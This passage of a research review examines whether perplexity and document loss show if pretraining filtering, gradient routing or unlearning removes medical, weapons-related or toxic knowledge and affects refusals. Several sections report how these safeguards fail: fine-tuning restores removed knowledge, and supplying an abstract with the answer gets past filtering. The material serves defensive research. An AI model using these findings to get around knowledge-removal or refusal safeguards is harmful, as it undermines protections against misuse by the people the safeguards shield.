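Magnusson and colleagues argue that perplexity is best used to show what a model *is* learning, not what it *should* be learning. A low perplexity does not show which feature of the text the model has learned or whether learning it is desirable. In their clearest example, the same model had a perplexity of 391,171 on arXiv papers from one source and 14 on academic papers from another. The arXiv text contained a lot of LaTeX, the code used to typeset equations. The gap reflects how the two datasets were prepared, rather than a difference in scientific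 knowledge.

The same mistake is possible with forum perplexity. Magnusson and colleagues found that about 5% of the strings in a model's vocabulary accounted for roughly half of its total loss because those strings are so common. A forum's perplexity therefore depends heavily on ordinary words and punctuation. The researchers suggest measuring the average loss on particular strings instead. For toxic text, a researcher could track specific slurs, although a model also needs to predict slurs in news reports and in posts that object to them.

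Their results suggest that the forums may add little to a general measure. They ranked the six models by perplexity on each source and correlated those rankings with the models' rankings on eight ordinary benchmarks. For each benchmark, the correlation is the same to two decimal places whether the source is 4chan, the Manosphere or a sample of Dolma's books, web pages, papers and code, so the models almost certainly came in the same order on all three. Choosing between these models by perplexity on 4chan would have led to the same choice as using a sample of general text.

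Model size also confounds forum perplexity as a safety score. Among the Pythia models, larger ones had lower perplexity on every domain. If high perplexity on toxic text counted as a sign of safety, each larger model would look less safe, regardless of how it behaved.

Paloma contains a hint that filtering can raise perplexity on sensitive subjects. The models trained on C4 and mC4-en, two filtered collections of web pages, became worse at predicting 65 and 43 domains respectively as training continued. For one of the mC4-en domains, Magnusson and colleagues suggest that the filters may have blocked words common in discussions of dating and sexuality. If so, the model became worse at predicting ordinary conversation about relationships, which would count as an improvement on a measure where higher loss on sexual text is better.

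### Dolma's toxicity filters

To test filtering directly, Soldaini and colleagues trained two small classifiers on the Jigsaw Toxic Comments dataset, a collection of forum comments that people had labelled as insults, threats, obscenity and so on. One classifier detects "hate" and the other "NSFW" ("not safe for work") content. The second name is misleading. Soldaini and colleagues note that this classifier, which learned from toxic comments labelled obscene, targets toxic content that mentions sexual or obscene topics, not sexual content in general.

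The filters score each sentence on a web page and delete those above a threshold. Soldaini and colleagues compared two thresholds with no filtering at all:

- A threshold of 0.4 removed between 5.5% and 7.3% of the text.
- A threshold of 0.0004 removed between 29.1% and 34.9%, since it deletes a sentence on even slight evidence of toxicity.

The Dolma team trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters on each version of the data, using up to 150 billion tokens. They report that filtering improved performance, illustrating this with HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense. The stricter threshold of 0.0004 generally gave better benchmark results than 0.4, but they chose 0.4 for the released corpus. Their other filters removed mostly different text, so combining them with the stricter threshold would have left the corpus short of its target size.

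The experiment does not isolate toxicity, so it does not show that toxic text harms a model's general abilities. A filter that deletes about a third of the web text must remove many sentences that few people would call toxic. Some of the gain could come from deleting badly written or repetitive text that happened to receive a slightly higher toxicity score.

Soldaini and colleagues also plotted perplexity on 4chan, Gab and the Manosphere during these training runs, but they did not say in the text whether the toxicity filter raised or lowered it. They based their decisions about the corpus primarily on the benchmarks.

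Filtering abusive language out of the training data could raise or lower a model's perplexity on the forums. The filtered model is trained on less abusive language, which should raise its perplexity. But with a fixed training budget, it is also trained on more of everything else, which could make it better at predicting the ordinary words that dominate the average.

Another experiment by Soldaini and colleagues suggests that the first effect might be small. They trained models on different mixtures of sources and measured perplexity on academic papers. Academic and reference material made up 4.9% of one mixture and 24.2% of another, yet the two models had nearly identical perplexities. They conclude that a fairly small share of text from a domain can be enough for a model to fit that domain well. If the same is true of toxic text, a filter that misses even a modest amount of it may barely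 change forum perplexity.

### The missing refusal test

Neither study measured harmful answers or refusals. Both used the same eight benchmarks, which cover school science, reading comprehension, common sense and similar skills. Both also used base models, which had received no safety training and so had no trained refusal behavior for a filter to strengthen or weaken. Soldaini and colleagues point out that developers often filter toxic text to make toxic output less likely, but their experiment tested only whether filtering hurt general performance.

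Perplexity on 4chan could therefore rise whether filtering makes a model safer or less safe. A filtered model might produce less abuse because it has seen less, but it might also be worse at recognising abuse, which could make it harder to teach the model what to refuse.

A more recent experiment bears on the second possibility, although it added toxic text instead of filtering it out. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) describes models trained on data containing between 0% and 25% 4chan posts. One test showed the models four examples, then asked them whether a passage was toxic. Performance across all the benchmarks stayed broadly stable as the share of 4chan text grew. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, accuracy was 31.2% with no 4chan text and 32.8% with 20%. Guessing would score 25%, so these models had little academic knowledge to lose. The results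 give some reason to doubt that a moderate amount of toxic text damages general ability, but neither answering exam questions nor labelling toxic passages tests whether a model refuses harmful requests.

To test whether higher perplexity on toxic forum posts predicts more refusals, researchers would need to give the same safety training to two models, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, then check whether the model with higher perplexity refuses harmful requests more often. They would need to repeat this with several filters and training runs, because a single pair of models could match the prediction by chance.

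## Filtering medicine and weapons knowledge out of pretraining

Filtering a subject out of the training data should leave a model that predicts text on that subject badly, but it is less clear whether the model would also refuse questions about it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested both on models trained on data with medical text filtered out. They measured the models' loss on medical articles, asked them medical questions, and then tried to teach them to refuse such questions.

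### Medicine as a stand-in for weapons

Rathi and Radford could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They tried to remove medical knowledge (the forget domain) while keeping knowledge of other subjects (the retain domains), of which biology was the closest to medicine. A developer trying to remove knowledge of biological weapons would face a similar problem, because much of the dangerous material overlaps with ordinary science.

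The boundary between the two subjects is partly a matter of choice. Rathi and Radford counted clinical information, human physiology, virology and neurology as medical, mostly because the medical exams they used as tests cover them. They did not count psychiatry, public health or pregnancy, so a filtered model could still learn a lot about health.

They measured loss on medical articles from PubMed, biology papers from bioRxiv, and a general set of papers from arXiv and PhilPapers. They used a language model to discard documents that were in the wrong set, then removed individual tokens that did not belong. As a result, the medical loss reflected medical content much more closely than an average over whole documents would have.

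### Filtering documents and filtering tokens

Document filtering deletes every document that a classifier labels as medical. But medical text is widespread. In the educational web pages that Rathi and Radford used for training, only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens, while 37% were more than one-tenth medical. A document filter must therefore either delete a lot of harmless text or keep a lot of medical text.

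Token filtering targets individual tokens within a document, and Rathi and Radford tried two versions. With token masking, the model reads the medical tokens as context, but training ignores its predictions of them. Token removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. For the sentence "The nurse inserted the catheter before lunch", a model trained with masking reads the whole sentence but isn't trained to predict "inserted the catheter". With removal, it reads "The nurse", placeholders and "before lunch". Masking keeps the sentence coherent, but the model may still learn something about catheters by using the word to predict what follows.

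To label the tokens, Rathi and Radford started with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. They found 600 medical features and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker activation to keep phrases whole. Running this on the full training data would have taken too much compute, so they used the labels to train a small classifier. The classifier had an F1 score of 0.894 on web pages it had not seen.

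Token filtering did less damage to knowledge of biology than document filtering did. Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million parameters and varied the cutoff so that the filters deleted between 3% and 50% of all tokens. At the same medical loss, the models trained on token-filtered data had a lower biology loss.

### From a difference in loss to a compute slowdown

It is hard to say whether a given rise in medical loss is large or small. Rathi and Radford therefore converted it into compute, the amount of calculation used in training. Their measure, the compute slowdown, is based on how little compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as the filtered one does. The calculation has four steps:

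1. Train unfiltered models of several sizes and plot their medical loss against compute, with both axes on a logarithmic scale. Join the points with straight lines.
2. Train a filtered model with compute C(f) and record its medical loss, L(f).
3. Read off C(b), the compute at which an unfiltered model would have the same loss, L(f).
4. Divide C(f) by C(b) to get the slowdown.

If the points lie on a single straight line, the loss follows a power law: it is proportional to C^(−α), where α is the steepness of the line. Let L(u) be the loss of an unfiltered model trained with the same compute as the filtered one. Then

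L(f) / L(u) = [C(b) / C(f)]^(−α) = slowdown^α

and so

slowdown = [L(f) / L(u)]^(1/α)

At 1.8 billion parameters, the largest size Rathi and Radford trained, token removal produced a more than 7,000-fold slowdown and document filtering a slowdown of about 30-fold. They increased the training data in proportion to the parameters, so compute grew roughly with the square of the parameter count. This implies that the model trained with token removal predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters, and the document-filtered model about as well as an unfiltered one with about 330 million.

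The power 1/α makes the slowdown very sensitive to small differences in loss. Rathi and Radford don't state an exponent for the curve they plot, so this example assumes that α is 0.05. Then 1/α is 20, and a 10% higher loss gives a slowdown of 1.1^20, or about 6.7-fold. A 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to a loss about 56% higher.

| Slowdown | Rise in loss if α = 0.03 | Rise in loss if α = 0.05 | Rise in loss if α = 0.10 |
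|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| 30 | 11% | 19% | 41% |
| 7,000 | 30% | 56% | 142% |

A 56% rise would still be very large. But the slowdown is 7,000 times for token removal and 30 times for document filtering, which makes token removal look more than 200 times as strong. In the middle column, token removal raises the loss about three times as much as document filtering does.

The same sensitivity affects the study's finding that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. Suppose filtering adds 0.5 nats to the loss at every model size. If the unfiltered loss is 4.0 nats, the slowdown is (4.5 / 4.0)^20, or about 11. For a larger model with an unfiltered loss of 3.0 nats, it is (3.5 / 3.0)^20, or about 22. The slowdown doubles even though the gap in nats stays the same. Rathi and Radford have separate evidence that filtering strengthens with scale, since the medical loss of their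 filtered models fell more slowly with compute than that of the unfiltered ones. However, the growth in the slowdown still overstates the change in the loss.

The 7,000 figure also seems to depend on extrapolation. The equivalent unfiltered model would have only about 22 million parameters, while the smallest model in the main series had 61 million. The figure is accurate only if the line continues in the same direction below the measured points. The figure of 30 does not require extrapolation.

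In models of up to 521 million parameters, starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective, as measured by the slowdown. With α at 0.05, that corresponds to a difference of about 12% in the loss.

### Answers to medical questions

Rathi and Radford point out that loss somewhat favours token masking, because a masked model isn't trained to predict medical tokens and the test measures how well it predicts them. They therefore also tested the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical exams and open questions, after fine-tuning them for each format.

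The filtered models scored near chance on two multiple-choice tests, one from Indian medical entrance exams and the other based on the United States medical licensing exam. Their scores in other sciences and in non-scientific subjects stayed about the same, although token filtering slightly reduced the biology score. High document loss therefore coincided with missing knowledge. The filters also differed more clearly in loss than in exam scores, because accuracy can't fall much further once a model is guessing.

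The open questions were common health searches, and another language model graded the answers. Token filtering cut correctness about tenfold according to the main text and up to twentyfold according to a figure caption. Relevance and coherence fell three- or fourfold. Document filtering had a milder effect.

When asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model gave the correct answer, contaminated food. The model trained with masking answered with bullying, peer pressure and social media, and the one trained with removal gave a repetitive description of cell division. Both of these answers reflect ignorance rather than refusal, but the SORRY-Bench rule would count them as refusals.

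### Teaching the filtered models to refuse

Rathi and Radford then gave the chat versions of these models refusal training, using health questions paired with one-sentence refusals and ordinary requests paired with normal answers. A model that learned the intended rule would refuse new health questions and still answer everything else. They repeated the training with three random seeds and used a language model to judge the responses.

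| Pretraining data | Medical loss | Refusals of new health questions | Refusals of ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Lowest | The baseline | The baseline |
| Document filtering | Higher | Only slightly more frequent than refusals of ordinary requests | Frequent |
| Token masking | Higher than with document filtering | Slightly below the baseline | Almost none |
| Token removal | Higher than with document filtering | About twice the baseline | No notable increase |

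Models with higher loss on medical documents did not always refuse more health questions. Compared with the unfiltered model, the model trained with token removal refused more, but the one trained with masking refused slightly fewer despite its higher medical loss. The document-filtered model mostly failed to learn which questions to refuse. It did better in a second experiment, where the models had to produce a single special refusal token instead of a sentence, but it still did slightly worse than the unfiltered model.

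The success of token removal is surprising because a model might seem to need some knowledge of a subject to recognise questions about it. Rathi and Radford suggest that the model only has to separate words it was trained on from words it was not. They tested this with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The filtered models were nearly as good as the unfiltered one at separating medical from non-medical tokens, and the gap closed as the models grew. But small filtered models were much worse at telling text about neurology from text about infectious disease.

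This makes the result less applicable to weapons. A developer usually wants a model to refuse some questions about viruses and answer others, which requires the finer distinction that the filtered models had trouble making. The refused questions were also harmless health searches, and the models had just been trained to refuse them. The experiment therefore tests how easily a model learns to refuse a whole subject, not whether filtering alone makes it decline harmful requests.

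### Weapons knowledge measured with exam questions

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has filtered documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered. They compared the two models in each pair on WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge related to such weapons.

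At the cutoff they chose, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% relative reduction because guessing would score 25%:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 = 33%

The fall is well outside the reported margins of 0.4 points on each score. But the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points better than guessing, so it had shown little of this knowledge. Two-thirds of that advantage remained after filtering.

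Chen and colleagues also used loss to check that filtering had not damaged ordinary abilities. They measured perplexity on prose and code, and found no significant drop in those abilities. They also tried using loss to find harmful documents, by flagging any document that a model specialised in harmful weapons text predicted much better than an ordinary model did. They eventually chose a different classifier, fine-tuned on labelled examples.

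That classifier was hard to choose from test scores alone. A prompted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled artificial test documents best, with an F1 of 0.96. But when Chen and colleagues added a prompted labeller as a second stage of the filter, the resulting models did slightly *better* on the weapons questions than models trained without filtering. They suspect that the artificial documents were too unlike real training data.

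O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, looked more closely at what the exam questions measure. They filtered biology text related to weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their strong filter deleted every document with at least two terms from a blocklist of about 6,000, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. Their weak filter did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it used a classifier to keep some flagged documents.

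Many of the WMDP biology questions were easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer gave an accuracy of 46%. Three other language models all answered 405 of the questions correctly when shown only the four answer choices. O'Brien and colleagues therefore reported accuracy separately for those questions and the remaining 868.

| Model | All questions | Guessable questions | Remaining questions |
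|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

The strong filter looks better on the full set of questions. The weak filter looks marginally better when the guessable questions are excluded, but the gap is less than one point, which is probably noise with 868 questions. By Chen and colleagues' formula, the strong filter removed 47% of the above-chance accuracy on the remaining questions, and the weak filter removed 51%. These figures are not directly comparable with the 33%, because the models, filters and questions all differed.

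O'Brien and colleagues also ran a version of the exam that uses loss. They gave the model a question without the choices, computed the loss on each of the four possible answers, adjusted for length, and took the answer with the lowest loss as the model's choice. The filtered models scored at chance. Comparing the loss on different answers is a better use of loss than averaging it over biology papers, because general damage or an unfamiliar format would tend to raise the loss on all four answers.

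The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. Filtering withstood fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the relevant biology text better than any other defence tested. Benign fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not change the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text.

Rathi and Radford also found that the model with the highest loss was the easiest to restore to the unfiltered model's loss. They compared their filters with RMU, a method that pushes a trained model's internal activity towards a random pattern when it reads text from the domain it is meant to forget. RMU raised the medical loss to 10.73 nats, about three times the loss after token removal. Giving equal probability to all of the roughly 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary would produce a loss of about 11.5 nats, so the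 RMU model did little better than random guessing. Yet at 1.8 billion parameters, it needed only one-thirteenth as many fine-tuning tokens as the token-removal model to match the unfiltered model's loss. A model with a very high document loss can therefore still contain the knowledge in a form that a little training will restore.

Filtering left O'Brien and colleagues' models with a lasting ignorance of biological threats, but it did not make them decline to help. The researchers wrote 1,000 new questions about these threats, and the filtered models performed well when shown a scientific abstract containing each answer. The models had received no safety training, so nothing had taught them to withhold an answer given in the abstract. In practice, a model with a search tool could find such an abstract itself. Circuit breaking did suppress the answers, but every defence failed when the researchers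 both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

### Rewriting harmful text instead of deleting it

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) kept some harmful subjects in the training data but changed how the data presented them. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and had a language model rewrite the less severe harmful pages with context and explanation. One page was a historical postcard of a lynching with a short caption, which the model rewrote as a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong.

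The researchers turned pages with scores of 4 and 5 into dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other politely refuses and gives a reason. They then rewrote those dialogues as articles, which they called moral education. They added the dialogues and articles to the pretraining data of models with 1.7 billion parameters. Every model then received the same kind of chat and safety training.

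At that point the models looked about equally safe, with harmful-response rates near zero. Maini and colleagues then fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested them again to see how well the refusals lasted.

| Pretraining data | Harmful-response rate after benign fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten harmful pages | 33.6% |
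| With refusal dialogues as well | 25.1% |
| With moral education as well | 20.0% |

The model trained only on the safest pages gave the most harmful answers. Maini and colleagues did not report loss on harmful text, but this model's loss was probably higher than that of the model trained on unfiltered pages. If so, ranking the two by document loss would have wrongly made this model look safer.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The five-point gap is modest, and keeping only pages scored 0 removed a lot of mildly sensitive text along with the seriously harmful text. Refusal dialogues directly teach a model to refuse, so exposure cannot account for all of the improvement in the last three rows. The rewritten pages are the best evidence that exposure in a suitable context helps, because they explain harmful subjects without necessarily including refusals.

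Maini and colleagues think that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns does not learn how to respond to them. That would explain why exposure does not necessarily reduce refusal. The result fits the 4chan experiment in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. But it appears to conflict with the token removal results, in which the model with no exposure to medical words learned to refuse most readily.

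O'Brien and colleagues offer a hypothesis that may resolve the conflict. They suggest that filtering works well against precise knowledge, such as a laboratory technique, which a model can learn only from a small set of documents, but poorly against tendencies, such as being abusive or trying to help with a harmful request, because these require no special facts. They tested filtered models from *Safety Pretraining* and found that these did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered ones.

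Rathi and Radford offer a compatible explanation based on vocabulary. A model trained without medical text can treat unfamiliar words as a cue to refuse. Toxic text mostly uses words that also appear in harmless text, so a model trained without it lacks that cue and has to judge how people are using them. Weapons text probably contains both kinds. A question full of rare technical terms would resemble the medical case, while a request for help hurting someone might use only everyday words.

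Some researchers now leave the harmful documents in place and add commentary. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) adds a written reflection to every document with a harm score of 3 or more in its 500 billion tokens of training data. These documents make up 5.5% of the tokens. It also adds reflections to an equal amount of harmless text, so that the model does not associate them only with harmful subjects. The model still learns to predict the harmful documents, so its loss on such text should stay low whether or not the reflections teach it to refuse.

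## The same removal method on biology, warfare, virology, cybersecurity and nuclear text

Data filtering depends on classifiers, which make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier that O'Brien and colleagues built to detect hazardous biology. It caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. Gradient routing instead keeps the flagged text in the training data and controls where the model stores what it learns from that text. The developer reserves a small set of weights for the unwanted subject, trains the model so that knowledge of the subject collects there, and deletes those weights after training.

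Two recent versions of this technique cover biology, warfare, virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics between them. Both studies measure success by document loss.

### How selective gradient masking works

Shilov and colleagues' method, selective gradient masking, alters either the forward pass or the backward pass of a training step, depending on the label of the text. In the forward pass, the model reads a batch of text and predicts its tokens. In the backward pass, the software computes a gradient for every weight, which measures how a small change in the weight would affect the loss, and uses it to adjust the weight.

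Their models consist of a stack of blocks. Each block has attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and hidden units, which process each token separately. In every block, they reserved one of the 32 heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units for the forget domain. Training then works as follows:

1. When the text has a forget-domain label, the whole model makes the predictions and the software computes every gradient. It then sets the gradients of the unreserved weights to zero, so only the reserved weights change.
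2. When the text has a confident label for some other subject, the software switches off the reserved weights during the forward pass. The rest of the model learns to manage without them.
3. When the text has no label, training proceeds normally and can change any weight.
4. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

Step 3 limits the effect of labelling mistakes. Once training on the labelled examples has made the reserved weights good at predicting the subject, an example that the classifier missed tends to change mostly those weights. Shilov and colleagues call this absorption. They measured it with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the forget domain and leaving 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on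 965,000 Spanish tokens, so in effect less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the model. English and Spanish are much easier to separate than biology and medicine, though, because they share few words.

### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. They labeled each article only with the topic that Wikipedia's own classifier scored highest. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens. An article about a drug could be labeled as medicine and still contain a lot of biology, so the labels were imperfect even without artificial errors.

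They compared masking with a weak filter, which deleted the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also deleted articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. Every model had the same compute budget, so the models trained on filtered data used more of it on the remaining subjects.

Zeroing weights can make a model assign extremely low probabilities to a few tokens, which inflates the loss without removing much knowledge. Shilov and colleagues therefore trained a small correction to each model's output, one number per token in the vocabulary, before measuring its loss. They then converted the losses into a compute penalty. A penalty of 95% means that an unfiltered model could reach the same loss with 95% less compute, which is a 20-fold compute slowdown.

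| Test articles | Weak filter | Strict filter | Selective gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (forget domain) | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment (related) | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Culture, geography, history and society (general) | −10% | −15% | 5% |

A negative penalty means that the model predicted the text better than the unfiltered model did. Masking removed the most biology, but the percentages don't show clearly by how much. The three in the first row correspond to 20-fold, 25-fold and 100-fold slowdowns. The 100-fold figure depends on extrapolation, because a 99% penalty corresponds to 1% of the full compute and the smallest unfiltered model in the comparison used about 1.8%.

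The second row shows the effect on related subjects. Deleting only the biology articles made the model slightly worse at medicine, chemistry and the environment, as expected, since these subjects share so much material with biology. Masking had a much larger effect. Shilov and colleagues see this as a reasonable compromise, in which the model kept some of the related knowledge that the strict filter discarded but learned less biology from articles on those subjects than the weakly filtered model did. But the loss on a medical article averages over its biology and everything else in it, so we can't tell from that average whether a 38% penalty reflects the intended removal of biology or damage to medicine itself.

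Removal worsened performance on general subjects only slightly. Shilov and colleagues compared checkpoints with equal loss on the retained text and found that masking always gave a higher biology loss than either filter.

They also fine-tuned the models on biology text to see how quickly they relearned it. A model treated with RMU, the method that scrambles a finished model's internal activity, matched the unfiltered model's biology loss after 13 million tokens. The weakly filtered model needed 85 million, and the strictly filtered and masked models each needed 92 million. Some of the masked model's resistance might have come from its being slightly worse at everything, so they also compared it with filtered models whose training was stopped early, at about the same general loss. In that comparison, it resisted fine-tuning roughly as well as the weakly filtered model. Its biology loss also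 fell faster than the weakly filtered model's at the start of fine-tuning, which suggests that masking had removed some of the biology only superficially.

### Repeating the experiment with warfare

Shilov and colleagues then repeated the experiment with Wikipedia's "Military and Warfare" category as the forget domain and history, biography and transportation as the related subjects. As with biology, masking produced a higher loss on the forget domain than either filter did at any given loss on the retained text, and it finished with a somewhat higher loss on the retained text.

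The ranking of the methods therefore did not depend on a scientific vocabulary. Shilov and colleagues plotted the losses for warfare without converting them into compute penalties, so it is unclear whether removing warfare harms history more or less than removing biology harms medicine. They report the fine-tuning and token-level tests only for biology.

Wikipedia's articles on warfare are probably mostly history, so the result says little about whether masking would remove instructions for making weapons.

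### Separate modules for virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics

Deleting a subject from a model removes it for every user, including vaccine researchers and security engineers. In principle, a developer could give trusted users the masked model from before the deletion. But with Shilov and colleagues' standard settings, that model already had a compute penalty of 85% on biology, since only a few weights had learned from the biology articles. Looser settings reduced this penalty to 30% but made the later removal weaker (88% instead of 99%).

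Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, designed a model for this purpose. They kept a large core of hidden units in each block and added a small module for each sensitive subject, about a tenth of the core's width. They call the method GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. The output of each such layer is

output = core(x) + m(1) × module 1(x) + … + m(4) × module 4(x)

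where x is the layer's input and each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. With four modules, a developer can offer 16 combinations of subjects from one training run.

The separation during training is looser than in selective gradient masking. On virology text, the core and the virology module predict together. Training always updates the module, and updates the core half the time. On general text, training always updates the core, and a randomly chosen module joins in for one batch out of five. This trains the core to work both with and without the modules.

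Roland and colleagues trained their main models, which had 800 million parameters, on 16 billion tokens of general text and 40 million tokens from each of four sensitive domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for specialised code. The sensitive text came mostly from scientific papers, so they also included ordinary arXiv papers in the general data. Otherwise, a high loss on virology might only have meant that the model had seen few citations and section headings in training. This control works best for cybersecurity, because those papers also came from arXiv. The virology papers and some of the nuclear ones came from other repositories, which may have different conventions.

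Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with filtered models, each trained separately without the domains it was supposed to lack. They converted every loss into a compute ratio, the share of an unfiltered model's training compute needed to reach the same loss. A ratio of 1 means nothing has changed, and a lower ratio means the model has lost more of the domain. Averaged over the removed domains, GRAM had about the same ratio as the filtered models, and both stayed close to 1 on general text. They also plotted the four domains separately. In each, gradually turning up the domain's module from 0 to 1 raised the ratio steadily to about 1 (0.98 for virology), while the ratio for general text stayed flat.

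An average over domains can hide large differences between them. In a smaller experiment on children's stories, Roland and colleagues used four story topics as the subjects to isolate. The average ratio for removed topics was 0.77 with GRAM and 0.78 with filtering. For stories about deadlines, in a model that kept only the alien stories, the ratios were 0.61 and 0.65. GRAM closely matched filtering in both comparisons, but the effect of leaving a topic out of training depended on the topic.

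Roland and colleagues trained models with between 50 million and 5 billion parameters that kept virology and lacked the other three domains. Larger models had lower ratios on the missing domains, with both GRAM and filtering. They suggest that a small model improves on cybersecurity papers mainly by learning English, which it can learn just as well from general text, whereas a larger model goes on to learn the subject. If that is right, document loss on a specialist domain is a better measure of specialist knowledge in a large model than in a small one. The trend up to 800 million parameters is based on three training runs per size, but the two largest sizes had only one each.

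Absorption also appeared here. When Roland and colleagues hid half of the labels from models with 400 million parameters, the average ratio on the removed domains was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering. GRAM's ratio on general text was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99. Gradient routing has therefore tolerated missing labels in both Spanish stories and scientific papers, which makes this tolerance one of the better-supported claims about the method.

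### Which words become harder to predict

A rise in a domain's average loss could come from specialist terms, from ordinary words such as "the" and "percentage", or from both. Higher loss on specialist terms would suggest that the model has lost knowledge of the subject, while higher loss on ordinary words would suggest that it has become worse at reading that style of text. To see which, Roland and colleagues took one sentence each from virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics and coloured every token by how much its loss had risen compared with the unfiltered model.

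| Domain | Subject of the sentence | Tokens with large rises |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | How a herpes virus lies dormant | "latency", "expression", "viral" |
| Cybersecurity | How to score attacks on a classifier | "attack", "misclassify", "instances" |
| Nuclear physics | The energy of a nucleus as it splits | "fission", "scission", "PES" (potential energy surface) |

Loss on grammatical words and general vocabulary barely changed. When Roland and colleagues switched the relevant module back on, the increases in loss almost disappeared. We would expect this if the module held the specialist knowledge.

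The maps only illustrate the effect, however, because Roland and colleagues chose the sentences to show it. They also set the colour scale separately for each sentence, so the same shade of red can stand for different amounts of loss in virology and nuclear physics. The cybersecurity sentence is about fooling a machine-learning model. "Misclassify" and "instances" are machine-learning terms, and a language model could predict both poorly without having lost any knowledge of how to break into a computer.

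A map of this kind also can't show whether the removal will last. Roland and colleagues made the same maps for MaxEnt, which trains a finished model to spread its probability evenly over possible next tokens in the forget domain, and loss rose on the same sorts of words. Yet fine-tuning on about half a million tokens from each forget domain undid most of MaxEnt's effect, while GRAM withstood it about as well as filtering did.

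Shilov and colleagues were concerned that a few tokens with enormous losses might account for the whole rise in biology loss, so they plotted the distribution of losses over all the tokens in their biology test set. Masking shifted the distribution towards moderately higher losses without producing a long tail of extreme ones. They describe the rise as broad, whereas Roland and colleagues describe theirs as concentrated on a sparse set of terms. The two findings are compatible because a distribution covers the whole test set without identifying the words, while a map identifies the words but covers only a single sentence.

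Without either, the average leaves a wide range of possibilities. *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* describes an earlier experiment that sent just 20 virology-related tokens, such as "COVID" and "RNA", to reserved weights. Deleting those weights raised the loss by 0.182 nats on virology text and 0.032 nats on general text. Suppose that the ordinary words in the virology text became harder by the same 0.032 nats. The rise on the specialist terms then depends on how common they are:

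| Specialist terms as a share of virology tokens (assumed) | Implied rise on those terms |
|---|---|
| 5% | 3.03 nats |
| 10% | 1.53 nats |
| 30% | 0.53 nats |

A rise of 3 nats divides a term's probability by about 20, and a rise of half a nat divides it by less than 2. The measured average is also consistent with a rise of 0.182 nats on every token, including "the". The loss rose on tokens outside the list of 20, so the deletion affected more than those words. To find out whether it affected related terms or ordinary prose, a researcher could label the tokens and report a separate average for each group.

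### Checking perplexity against answers

Even a rise confined to specialist terms might not stop a model answering questions about the subject. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, tested this for unlearning, the removal of knowledge from a finished model. They grouped Wikipedia passages into ten clusters by meaning and drew 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. After removing a set, they measured perplexity at three levels:

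- **L1** is the forget set itself.
- **L2** is other passages from the same cluster.
- **L3** is passages from the other nine clusters.

They used two chat models and three unlearning methods. In all six combinations, perplexity rose most at L1 and least at L3. With gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict the forget set badly, perplexity on the forget set rose almost 13-fold for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With the other two methods, it rose by 5% to 65%.

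For one combination, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with gradient ascent, Su and colleagues also wrote multiple-choice questions based on the passages. The model had to answer them without seeing the passages.

| Level | Perplexity after ÷ before | Approximate rise in loss | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, forget set | 4.97 | 1.60 nats | 9.3 points |
| L2, same cluster | 3.49 | 1.25 nats | 3.6 points |
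| L3, other clusters | 2.31 | 0.84 nats | 2.9 points |

The two measures rank the three levels in the same order, but this is only weak support for using perplexity as a guide to lost knowledge, since two rankings of three items would match by chance one time in six. Su and colleagues caution that the check covers only one model and one algorithm and does not validate perplexity for unlearning in general.

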